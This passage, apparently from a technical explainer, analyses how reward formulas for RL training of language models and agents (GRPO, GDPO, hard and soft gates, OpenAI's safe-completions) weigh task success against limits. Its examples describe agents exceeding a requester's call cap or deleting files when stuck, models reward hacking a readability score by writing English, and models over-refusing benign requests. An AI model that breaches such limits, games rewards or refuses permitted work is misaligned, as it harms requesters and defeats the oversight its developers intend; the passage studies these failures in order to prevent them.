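| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by σ | 29.3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures at both model sizes. The gains were modest, at about two points of accuracy, and the format gain nearly disappeared in the larger model.

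The variant without division was almost as accurate as GRPO but never produced the required format, a failure that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed. The effective-weight formula doesn't explain this result, because removing $\sigma_R$ leaves the ratio between the terms unchanged. A likely reason is that division helps groups in which correctness barely varies. If four responses are equally correct and only one has the right format, GRPO scales that difference up to a full-sized advantage. Without division, a difference of 1 in format competes with differences of up to 6 in correctness from other groups in the batch.

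*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) offers a related explanation of why removing the division by the standard deviation has a drawback. It analyzes the division as an adaptive step size. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the variance of a yes-or-no reward is *p*(1 − *p*), so GRPO takes larger steps on problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

Declared weights still matter under GDPO. In *DECOMPOSER*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train models that turn music files into readable program code, with a weight of 1.0 on reproducing the music and 0.5 on readability. Raising the readability weight gave more readable programs that matched the music less well.

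### How GDPO moves the price of a breach

GDPO evens out influence by letting the price move. A success adds $1/\sigma_{\text{task}}$ to the sum, and keeping the limit adds $w/\sigma_{\text{adh}}$. The price of a breach, counted in successes, is therefore

$$w\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{adh}}}$$

and changes from group to group. Suppose a developer sets the weight at 1.2, above the largest possible gain in a yes-or-no task reward, so that no overstep can pay. In a group of eight on a hard job, one run breaks the cap and finishes, four keep the cap without finishing, and three do neither. These are the advantages, using the standard deviation that divides by *n*:

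| Outcome | Runs | Reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstep | 1 | 1.0 | +0.49 | +1.45 |
| Shortfall | 4 | 1.2 | +0.84 | +0.82 |
| Double failure | 3 | 0 | −1.28 | −1.58 |

GRPO ranks the shortfalls above the overstep, as the developer intended. GDPO reverses the order because success is rarer than adherence in this group, and normalization gives more weight to the rarer score. The penalty for overstepping falls from the equivalent of 1.2 successes to about 0.8. The batch step can't restore the intended order, since it shifts and rescales every sum in the same way.

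The effective penalty for breaking the cap, relative to the reward for finishing, can also rise. It is about 1.8 if only one of the eight runs breaks the cap and four finish. To ensure that a run that finishes by breaking the cap never scores above one that respects the cap but doesn't finish, a developer using GDPO with two yes-or-no scores needs a weight above about 1.5 for groups of eight and about 2.1 for groups of sixteen. A higher weight also increases the incentive to do nothing, so per-term normalization narrows the range of useful weights from both sides. A developer could avoid this by using GDPO for preferences and keeping limits outside the normalized sum. A penalty weight that changes during training complicates the arithmetic further.

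### Tiny differences between correct responses

GDPO's first step has another flaw, which appears most clearly when the main score doesn't vary. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, consider a group of eight in which every response is correct. Correctness then has no spread and contributes nothing. If a secondary score, such as one for length, is equal for seven responses and lower by δ for the eighth, the eighth lies 7δ/8 below the mean. The standard deviation, dividing by *n* − 1, is δ/√8, so its standardized score is

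$$-\frac{7\delta/8}{\delta/\sqrt{8}} = -\frac{7}{\sqrt 8} \approx -2.47$$

The δ cancels. A gap of 0.01 costs the response exactly as much as a gap of 0.5.

In the comparison group, four responses are correct with a full secondary score, and the other four are wrong with a secondary score of 0. Each wrong response gets −0.94 on each term, or −1.87 in total. A correct response can therefore lose more for a secondary score 0.01 too low than a wrong response loses for being wrong. If a judge model supplies the secondary score, that 0.01 may be noise.

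Plain GRPO has the same problem. It also gives −2.47 in the all-correct group, while a wrong response in the half-correct group gets only −0.94. The two methods differ in groups with both right and wrong answers, where GRPO keeps a 0.01 difference in the secondary score small relative to a difference of 1 in correctness. GDPO scales both scores to the same spread, so even a tiny difference gets its full declared weight in every group where the secondary score varies.

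All-correct groups become more common as a model improves. When Leng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GDPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, 16% of the mathematics groups in the final updates had eight correct answers. Giving zero weight to the secondary rewards that depend on the main score raised the mathematics score by more than seven points on each of three models, but lowered the writing score by more than four. Leng and colleagues' remedy keeps these rewards but restricts how they can reorder responses that the main score already ranks.

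GDPO also compares less favorably with GRPO in these experiments than in Liu and colleagues' own. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, GDPO scored 54.3 to GRPO's 54.7 with Qwen3-4B-Base, 58.4 to 57.9 with Qwen3-8B-Base, and 53.9 to 55.3 with OLMo-3-7B. Every reward in this mixture lay between 0 and 1, so GDPO had less scale mismatch to correct than in the tool-calling task. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO at three of four model sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

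### Three other ways to normalize

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standardizing each reward before adding them together, without GDPO's batch step. It proves that if *K* rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, whatever its scale. With two rewards, that is about 0.71 each. Under GRPO, an uncorrelated reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward, so rewards with a larger spread are more strongly correlated with the advantage.

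They saw this domination when they trained models to translate English into Japanese using one score for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, partly because the model wrote English, which the readability formula scored highly. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly and the judge preferred the output 68.8% of the time.

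Other methods also reduced reward hacking. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% of MO-GRPO's. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language cut GRPO's rate to 1.2% and closed most of the gap in quality. Dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured on older data, prevented the reward hacking about as well. A fixed divisor doesn't magnify a 0.01 difference in reward within an all-correct group, and it keeps the penalty for a breach constant. But it requires a separate measurement pass and can become unstable when the statistics differ between domains. Ichihara and colleagues caution that weighting normalized rewards equally can be a problem when some matter more than others, as with safety and style.

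Bai and colleagues' Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) replaces the standardized score with a quantile score. It sorts the group's scores on each term, measures the gaps between neighbors and compresses large gaps with a logarithm. It then spaces the responses along a bell curve in proportion to these gaps, which keeps one outlier from accounting for most of the update. A second step, called whitening, removes correlations between terms so that a quality measured by two rewards isn't counted twice.

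On a smaller model in Meituan's LongCat-Flash family, RDPO scored 83.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, against 78.6% for GDPO and 76.5% for GRPO. But it scored lowest of the three on a creative writing benchmark, at 21.5% against 24.0% and 26.1%. On LongCat-Flash itself, RDPO scored only slightly higher than GRPO on IFEval (90.4% against 89.5%), but about ten points higher on a benchmark of hard user prompts (76.1% against 65.8%). On GuideBench, which tests whether a model follows the guidelines of a particular domain, RDPO scored 87.0%, above GRPO's 84.4% but slightly below the 87.8% the model scored before this training.

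The quantile score doesn't fix the problem with the all-correct group. RDPO divides each gap by the sum of the gaps in the group, so when only one response differs, its gap fills the whole score range whether the original gap was 0.01 or 0.5.

Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO keeps the weighted sum and changes only the denominator. It replaces the covariances with correlations, which have no scale, so a wide-ranging term cannot dominate the denominator. This preserves the declared penalty for a breach. In the all-correct group, the denominator is about 1, so a gap of 0.01 moves the response by only about −0.009. In coding experiments with seven rewards, CorrGRPO solved a larger average share of problems than GRPO at all four model sizes, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. In tool calling, it gained about 2.7 points on two models.

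Its formula can fail on tasks with limits. If a group contains only oversteps and shortfalls, success and adherence have a correlation of −1, and the four correlations under the square root add up to zero. Only a tiny constant remains in the denominator, so at unequal weights the advantages would become enormous unless the developer clips them. Such groups are common on the hard jobs in the ten-call example, because almost the only way to finish is to exceed the cap.

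### What to log during training

Since declared weights don't determine influence, a developer should record how much of the advantage each term actually supplies. For GRPO, one suitable measure is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\sigma_R^2}$$

A term's share of the advantage is its effective weight times its correlation with the advantage, and the shares add up to 1. In the group of eight runs with one success and four adherent runs, adherence accounts for 65% of the advantage if the successful run kept the limit and 80% if it did not, although both declared weights are 1. The same formula applies to GDPO, with standardized scores replacing raw scores and *u* replacing *R*.

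Averages over a batch can hide groups in which one response or one task dominates. Bai and colleagues record the largest share of the total absolute advantage that falls on a single response. In the all-correct group, the response that scored 0.01 lower accounts for half of that total. Leng and colleagues track the cosine between the advantages and the standardized main score, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For writing tasks trained with GDPO, the cosine was at most 0.76 near the end of training, which suggests that secondary rewards were pulling the update away from the main score.

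A share can also be negative, which is the most useful warning for a limit set by the requester. In the earlier group of four runs at a hard job, only the run that exceeded the cap finished, and it got an advantage of +1.73 from the success reward alone. Adding an adherence term with a weight of 0.5 changes the rewards to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but that run's advantage stays at +1.73. The developer would see shares of 200% for success and −100% for adherence in the log, which means the update was making the breach more likely even though the reward penalized it.

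## Paying for task success only when the limits are respected

A weighted sum can reinforce a breach that it penalizes, as in the group of four runs at a hard job where the only run that finished had exceeded the cap. A gate takes the reward for finishing away from such a run. The hard gate pays for task success only if the run kept every limit:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the run kept every limit}]$$

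The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. With $B$ equal to 1 for a run that broke a limit, the same rule reads

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(1-B) = R_{\text{task}} - R_{\text{task}}B$$

so a breach costs a run exactly what it earned for success. However much extra work the breach made possible, it cannot pay, and the developer has no break-even weight to find. But a run that was going to fail anyway loses nothing by breaking the limit.

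The product reward is a softer version. It multiplies the task score by a graded adherence score between 0 and 1, so a minor breach shrinks the reward and a severe one removes it. If both scores are yes-or-no, the product is the same as the hard gate. (The reverse arrangement, which pays for adherence only if the task succeeds, fails in other ways.)

Meta used an early, related rule to train Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. Training used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Under this rule, a very unsafe response still got a lower reward than a slightly unsafe one, whereas a hard gate gives both 0.

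### The ten-call agent under a gate

An honest attempt goes over the cap by accident 10% of the time, so on an easy job it earns 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on average.

| What the agent does | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|
| exceeds the cap | 0 | 0 |
| makes an honest attempt | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| does nothing | 0 | 0 |

An honest attempt is the best choice at any difficulty, as long as it has some chance of working. The gate therefore produces an agent that makes an honest attempt at every job, which no fixed weight could do.

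The choice with the highest expected reward only helps if training finds it. In the group of four runs at a hard job, the gate gives 0 to all four, the one that breached the cap and the three that respected it. Because the rewards are equal, GRPO no longer reinforces the breach, but the model also learns nothing from the group.

### When almost no run passes

A strict gate over many limits makes these empty groups common. When a group contains no pass, a yes-or-no reward gives GRPO no signal. If a single attempt passes with probability *p*, a group of *K* attempts contains no pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, as *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. If a request sets ten limits and the model keeps each one 80% of the time, independently, only about 11% of its responses (0.8¹⁰) keep all ten, and about 40% of groups of eight are empty. If the model also finishes the task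 only half the time, about 64% of groups are empty.

Measured pass rates fall in a similar way. In the experiments of *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a model without this training met every constraint on fewer than 10% of prompts once prompts had four constraints. At five constraints, a model trained with ordinary GRPO did so on about 12% of prompts, and one trained with the paper's stabilized version on about 20%. Both trained models were rewarded for the share of constraints met, which is a denser reward than a gate.

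A model that has already learned to break a limit is a worse starting point. Suppose earlier training on task success taught the ten-call agent to exceed the cap on 90% of its runs. Only one run in ten then stays within the cap, so 4.5% of runs earn a reward on easy jobs and 0.45% on hard ones. About 69% of groups of eight contain no rewarded run on easy jobs, and 96% contain none on hard ones. It is better to have the gate in place before the model learns to break the limit.

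*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns about this cold start with a gate that rewards intermediate steps only if the whole task succeeds. Hard gating works once the model succeeds sometimes, but gives it nothing to learn from if it never succeeds. *TRACE* (2026) similarly suggests, as a rule of thumb for GRPO, using a plain yes-or-no reward only if the untrained model succeeds on roughly 40% to 60% of attempts.

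There is some direct evidence that this hurts performance. In one experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training with a multiplicative driving score as the reward led to a lower final value of that score than methods that kept the constraints separate. The paper's explanation is that one violation collapses the whole learning signal. A faulty check does similar damage, because a false alarm erases the reward for a good run.

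### Replaying failures under an easier instruction

One remedy keeps the strict reward but increases the number of attempts that earn it. Zhang and colleagues do this by replaying failures under a shortened instruction. They compared the method with two alternatives on the same 16,000 training requests, most of which had several constraints. One alternative rewarded the model only for meeting every constraint, and the other rewarded it in proportion to the share it met. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the model met every constraint. IFBench is a harder test than IFEval.

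| Model and benchmark | Before training | All or nothing | Share met | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

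Across three models and seven benchmarks, the share reward beat the all-or-nothing reward in 17 of 21 comparisons, usually by a small margin. Replay beat both in all 21, so the all-or-nothing reward worked best once the model had successes to learn from.

Which failures are replayed matters less than replaying them at all. The method prioritizes failures that the model was uncertain about early in training, and later those that met most of the constraints. On IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.5% with randomly chosen failures and 81.0% with this schedule. Training on instructions alone had little effect on general ability, with scores on three reasoning benchmarks changing by between −2.4 and +2.8 points.

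For a cap on calls, a developer could change the number instead of deleting the constraint. If a run finished the job in 14 calls under a cap of 10, the replayed request would allow 14. The model would then train on the same behavior failing under one cap and succeeding under another. Zhang and colleagues did not test this variant.

### Starting with a loose limit and tightening it

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, start training with a loose limit. Their reward is a hard gate on a budget: a run earns its task reward only if its total cost is at most α. They adjust α for each task as follows:

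1. Keep a record of recent runs at the task, with their results and costs.
2. Find the smallest budget, never below the real one, at which the average reward of those runs would still be at least 0.5.
3. Use that budget for the next round of training.

The search reuses runs already generated during training. As the model learns to work with fewer resources, the budget shrinks toward the real limit.

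They prove the advantage of the gradual budget in a simple case. An agent walks down a binary tree of depth *H*, choosing left or right at each level, and only the leftmost of the 2^*H* end points fits the budget. An agent that chooses at random reaches it on average once in 2^*H* attempts, or once in 4,096 at depth 12. If the strict budget applies from the start, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with depth. With the gradual budget it grows no faster than *H*³, because half of the first runs earn a reward and the agent learns one more correct turn each round.

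They also trained language models to solve math problems within a token limit. The table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on SVAMP, a set of short word problems.

| Training | Correct | Correct and within the limit | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% | 138 |
| No limit | 91% | 0% | 121 |
| Real limit from the start | 61% | 61% | 5 |
| Limit tightened gradually | 74% | 74% | 3 |

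Training with the real limit from the start worked eventually, but the model started earning reward late and ended 13 points behind. A reward that penalized length without a fixed limit, as a weighted sum does, was competitive, but Tzannetos and colleagues had to make the penalty stronger than in earlier work and expect it to need retuning in each domain.

The method assumes that the developer knows the final limit in advance, and the model learned a single habit of being brief, without reading a limit in the prompt. An agent that serves many requesters has to obey the limit each one states. If the prompt says 10 while the gate accepts 20, early training rewards the agent for ignoring the prompt, so the prompt should state the looser limit that the gate is using.

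The method can also stall on the hard jobs in the ten-call example. The agent finishes only 5% of them within ten calls, far below the 50% target, so the training budget would stay above ten until the agent improved. If it never improved, training would keep accepting runs that break the real cap.

### A harmless failure earns the same as a serious breach

Under a hard gate, an agent that runs out of calls and stops earns 0, and so does one that makes 40 calls and uses up a quota its colleagues needed. As with any yes-or-no check, once the agent has made an eleventh call, the reward gives it no reason to stop or to avoid worse damage.

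The gate also gives the agent little reason to reduce slips. If the ten-call agent stopped slipping, its expected reward on a hard job would rise only from 0.045 to 0.05. And because attempting a job always has a higher expected reward than skipping it, the gate encourages the agent to attempt hard jobs that a requester with a strict cap might prefer it to skip.

A developer can separate the two kinds of zero by paying a small amount *q* for a run that kept every limit but didn't finish. A safe completion still earns 1 and any breach still earns 0. On a hard job an honest attempt then earns 0.045 + 0.855*q* and doing nothing earns *q*, so the attempt remains the better choice only if *q* is below about 0.31. On an easy job the bound is about 0.82. In general, with success rate *s* and slip rate *p*,

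$$q < \frac{s(1-p)}{s(1-p)+p}$$

Like the weight in the plain sum, *q* has to be chosen, but any value between 0 and 0.31 works on both kinds of job in the example, whereas no weight in the plain sum worked on the hard ones. A job that the agent finishes 1% of the time needs a *q* below about 0.08. Even a very small *q* has a large effect in the group of four, because normalization gives the runs the same advantages as training on adherence alone.

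Penalizing breaches can have the same effect as giving partial credit for harmless failures. Rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0 for a safe completion, a harmless failure and a breach produce the same GRPO advantages as rewards of 1, 0 and −0.25, since one set is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains agents that search the web, uses a penalty, giving unsafe answers a negative score and safe answers a score that rises with their helpfulness. A separate term rewards or penalizes each search query, because scoring only the final answer did not do enough to teach the agent to search safely.

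Neither version grades breaches by severity or distinguishes an agent that stops early from one that stops after doing something risky. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge model to compare whole runs within a group, so an early refusal can rank above a late abort. However, the developer can no longer set in advance how much each outcome counts against the others, because that depends on the judge.

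### Jobs that the agent cannot finish within the limits

Suppose a job needs at least 15 calls and the cap is 10. Every run then either exceeds the cap or fails, so it gets a reward of 0 under the gate, and the model learns nothing about what to do. The useful behavior is to stop and explain the problem, or to ask the requester for more calls.

Stopping or asking therefore needs its own reward. If every failed run that respects the limits receives *q*, an agent that gives up silently earns as much as one that reports the obstacle. The grader can instead reserve *q* for runs that end with an accurate report or a question the requester could act on. The bound above still applies, because if *q* is too high, the agent reports difficulties on jobs it could have finished.

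A developer can control this better by knowing which training jobs are impossible. Shen's check sorts the jobs before training by running a reference solution inside the cap. If a compliant solution exists, the grader can then withhold the reward for reporting that the job is impossible. If the model can ask questions, the training environment also needs a simulated requester who sometimes grants more calls, and the gate then uses the new cap.

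Other terms in the reward can cancel this one. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an attempt to use rewards previously designed for interactive models in safety training. Those rewards included an efficiency term that favored short conversations, which discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions at the risky points where it should have asked them. The redesigned reward lets safety dominate, penalizes refusals of harmless requests, and gives the efficiency term a small weight.

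### Penalties become cheaper inside a gate

Developers often add small penalties for long answers or wasted steps, but putting one inside a gate can give the agent a reason to break the limit. Suppose the ten-call agent loses 0.2 for slowness on every attempt, so the reward is $(R_{\text{task}} - 0.2)(1-B)$. On a hard job, an honest attempt now earns 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.2) = −0.135. Exceeding the cap earns 0, which is better for the agent, because the gate cancels the penalty along with the task reward.

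The derivation in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* covers the graded case. If δ is the strength of the violation, from 0 to 1, $r^+$ the task reward and λψ a penalty on some quantity ψ such as joint power, the robot receives

$$(1-\delta)\,r^+ - \lambda(1-\delta)\,\psi$$

At δ = 1, a hard gate, the robot has no incentive to waste a little power rather than a lot. The problem is worse when the same behavior affects both quantities, as when a violent movement breaks a torque limit and also consumes power. The paper replaces the penalty with a non-negative reward, exp(−ψ/μ), where the constant μ sets the scale. This reward is 1 when ψ is 0 and falls toward 0 as ψ grows, so a violation can only reduce the robot's reward. This follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on the results of the robot experiments.

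The reward needs more careful design for an agent that can choose to do nothing than for a robot that must keep moving. If a positive reward for speed is added inside the gate, an agent that stops at once receives all of it. Multiplying the success score by a speed factor between 0 and 1 avoids this, because speed then earns no reward without success.

### Safe-completions, a product reward at OpenAI

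*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, presents the best-documented product reward in a deployed model. Saachi Jain, who described the trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, is a co-author. The limits here come from OpenAI's content policies rather than from the user, and they often restrict what the user asked for.

OpenAI trained its earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that this works poorly on dual-use questions, where the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. The reasoning model o3 gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same details.

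Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In a first stage, the model learns from examples to reason about the written policy and choose among answering directly, giving only high-level help, and refusing with alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with two graders that read the prompt and the final answer:

- The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline, low-severity one.
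- The helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1, is high if the answer does what the user asked. It is also high if the answer serves the user indirectly, through a clear explanation of the refusal or a safe alternative.

The reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. An unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, even though it is fully safe. Indirect helpfulness separately rewards stopping well, which a plain gate does not do.

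Yuan and colleagues ran two comparisons. The controlled one used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the method of safety training. The other compared o3, trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, trained with safe-completions, but these two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability. They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each prompt. A model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. They averaged helpfulness over safe answers only.

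In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones, where the grader scores a bare refusal as 1. In the production comparison, GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

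The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two controlled models were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five people judged each comparison.

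| Reviewers' judgement | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety, 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| More helpful of the two answers | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Safe-completion training cut the share of clearly unsafe answers, as judged by reviewers, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. OpenAI used the method in both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, according to its announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*.

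These results show that judging the answer works better than judging the prompt. They are weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores, because the controlled comparison changed the example answers as well as the reward, and no version added the scores instead. The graders also read only the final answer, which isn't enough to check whether an agent stayed within a call limit.

### What a soft gate still trades away

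A graded safety score suits a policy that treats some violations as minor. It suits a strict requester limit less well, because multiplying the task and adherence scores gives a higher reward for a breach whenever the breach raises the task score by a larger factor than it lowers the adherence score. Suppose the requester caps an agent at ten calls, and the adherence score drops by 0.1 for each call over the cap. If the agent can finish 20% of a batch of work with ten calls and 65% with 14, staying within the cap gives a reward of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while making 14 calls gives 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39.

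A threshold closes this gap. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to adjust prompts instead of the model itself, multiplies a quality score by a safety score, using an exponent to set their balance. It replaces the result with 0 when safety falls below a minimum. For the ten-call agent, a developer could set the cutoff at exactly ten calls and use the product to grade less strict requirements, such as whether the agent used its permitted calls sensibly.

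Only requirements, not preferences, should be hard conditions for reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026) rewards a response only if it meets every item on a list of requirements, and it leaves optional items off the list because they added noise and pushed the model toward longer answers. Each item on the list lowers the share of responses that pass, so treating a preference as a limit makes the reward sparser without benefiting the requester.

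## Paying for adherence only when the task succeeds

A developer can also reverse the gate, so that a secondary score counts only if the run succeeded:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w\,S\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{task}}\ge\tau]$$

Here $S$ is a score between 0 and 1 for something other than the outcome, such as adherence, brevity or low cost, and τ is the task score that counts as success. With a yes-or-no task score, a failed run earns 0 regardless of $S$, and a successful run earns between 1 and 1 + *w*. Task success therefore takes priority, and $S$ only ranks the successful runs. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent trained this way. Its reward scales the terms for citing evidence, cost, redundant searches and penalized actions by the accuracy of the final answer, so the agent can't earn them with a wrong answer.

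Let $S$ be 1 if the ten-call agent kept the cap and 0 if it didn't. Exceeding the cap earns 0.9 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.9*w*) on an easy job and 0.05 × (1 + 0.9*w*) on a hard one. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent always does better by trying. But the honest attempt beats exceeding the cap only if

$$w > \frac{e-s}{s\,(1-p)}$$

where *s* is the success rate of an honest attempt, *e* that of a run that exceeds the cap, and *p* the rate of slips. The threshold is about 0.9 on easy jobs and 19 on hard ones.

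With a weight of 19, a safe completion gets 20 times the reward of an overstep, which is close to the hard gate. When the task score is yes-or-no, the reverse gate ranges from training on success alone (*w* = 0) to the hard gate (*w* very large). At every weight, a failed run gets the same reward even if it breaks a limit. Whether that matters depends on what the secondary score measures.

### A preference for short answers

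A requester who prefers short answers hardly cares how long a wrong answer is, and rewarding short wrong answers could teach the model to give up early on hard problems. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a four-billion-parameter coding agent, uses a reverse gate for this reason. A run that solves the task within *N* tokens receives a reward of 1, and a longer successful run of *n* tokens receives 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*). A run that solves the task but hits a limit on turns, time or tokens receives 0.5, and every failed run receives 0.

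Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 1,200 steps with a bonus for short correct answers, and in some runs added a length term on wrong answers. Before this training, the model got 88.8% of the MATH-500 problems right, using 5,553 tokens on average. Accuracy fell to between 62% and 66% in all three runs with the length term on wrong answers, even when that term was 30 times weaker than the bonus. In the two runs without that term, accuracy fell to 84.4% with an average of 2,255 tokens in one, and to 59.6% with 591 in the other.

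One stable run out of two is weak evidence that the gate prevents collapse. The cause of collapse is also unclear. Lee and colleagues argue that the length term steadily pushes wrong answers to become shorter, but their printed formula for these runs penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. Their own method keeps the gate, adjusts the length budget as correct answers get shorter, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It cut tokens by 62% on MATH-500 and kept accuracy close to the untrained model's.

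### A ban on deleting files

Suppose a requester asks an agent to repair a broken software build without deleting any files, and $S$ is 1 when the files are intact and 0 otherwise. Deleting a file lowers the reward by *w* only if the run succeeds, so the expected reduction is *w* times the chance of success. With a weight of 0.5, deletion lowers the expected reward by 0.4 on a job the agent finishes 80% of the time, and by 0.025 on a job it finishes 5% of the time. With a plain weighted sum, deletion would lower it by 0.5 in both cases.

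The reverse gate therefore penalizes a breach least when the agent is stuck, which is also when a drastic step is most tempting. On the harder job, deleting files increases the agent's expected reward if it raises the chance of success from 5% to anything above 7.5%. If the task still fails, the requester has a broken build and missing files, and the agent gets the same reward of 0 as if it had stopped and reported the problem.

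A developer can keep the length preference inside the gate and move the ban outside it:

$$R = R_{\text{task}}\,(1-B)\,(1+wS) - cB$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the run deleted a file, and $S$ is the brevity score. A run that deletes a file now earns −*c*, whether or not it succeeds. A run that deletes nothing earns 0 if it fails and at least 1 if it succeeds. As in the plain sum, *c* must be small enough that attempting the task has a higher expected reward than doing nothing. For the ten-call agent on hard jobs, with no brevity bonus, *c* must be below 0.45.

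Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, built a formula with terms both inside and outside the gate to train models that reason about images:

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of reasoning steps whose results match a reference solution. $R_{\text{cons}}$ is 1 if the final answer agrees with the last step. A wrong answer gets at most 0.10, for its format, however many steps match. A correct answer in the right format gets between 0.35 and about 1.21, so most of its reward depends on the steps. A correct solution that takes a different route from the reference therefore gets a lower reward.

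On four benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 64.4% after the full training, up from 60.3%. Removing either of the two kinds of extra training examples lowered the average to 63.0% or 63.5%, depending on which was removed. But Li, Sun and Zhao never tested the training without the gate, and they report one trained model per setting, so the experiments don't show what the gate contributed.

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, also object that a hard gate discards useful differences between failed runs. They normalize the main and secondary scores separately to get two advantages, $A_{\text{main}}$ and $A_{\text{sec}}$. If both have the same sign, they add them, with a weight α on the secondary one. If the signs differ, the combined advantage is

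$$A = A_{\text{main}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{sec}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right]$$

The bracket is always positive, so the secondary score can shrink the main advantage but never change its sign. With α = 1, a main advantage of −0.5 and a secondary advantage of +1 give +0.5 in a plain sum but about −0.02 here. If success is the main score, a failed run that left the files alone now ranks above a failed run that deleted some. But an overstep still ranks above a shortfall. A developer who wants the opposite order could make adherence the main score instead.

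### Multiplying by the secondary score

Choosing the threshold τ is easy when the task score is yes-or-no and harder when it is graded. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid the threshold by multiplying. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), gives a response of length ℓ the reward

$$R = R_{\text{task}}\cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

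where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. With α = 0.33, which they used for mathematics and code, a response of average length keeps about 75% of its task reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%.

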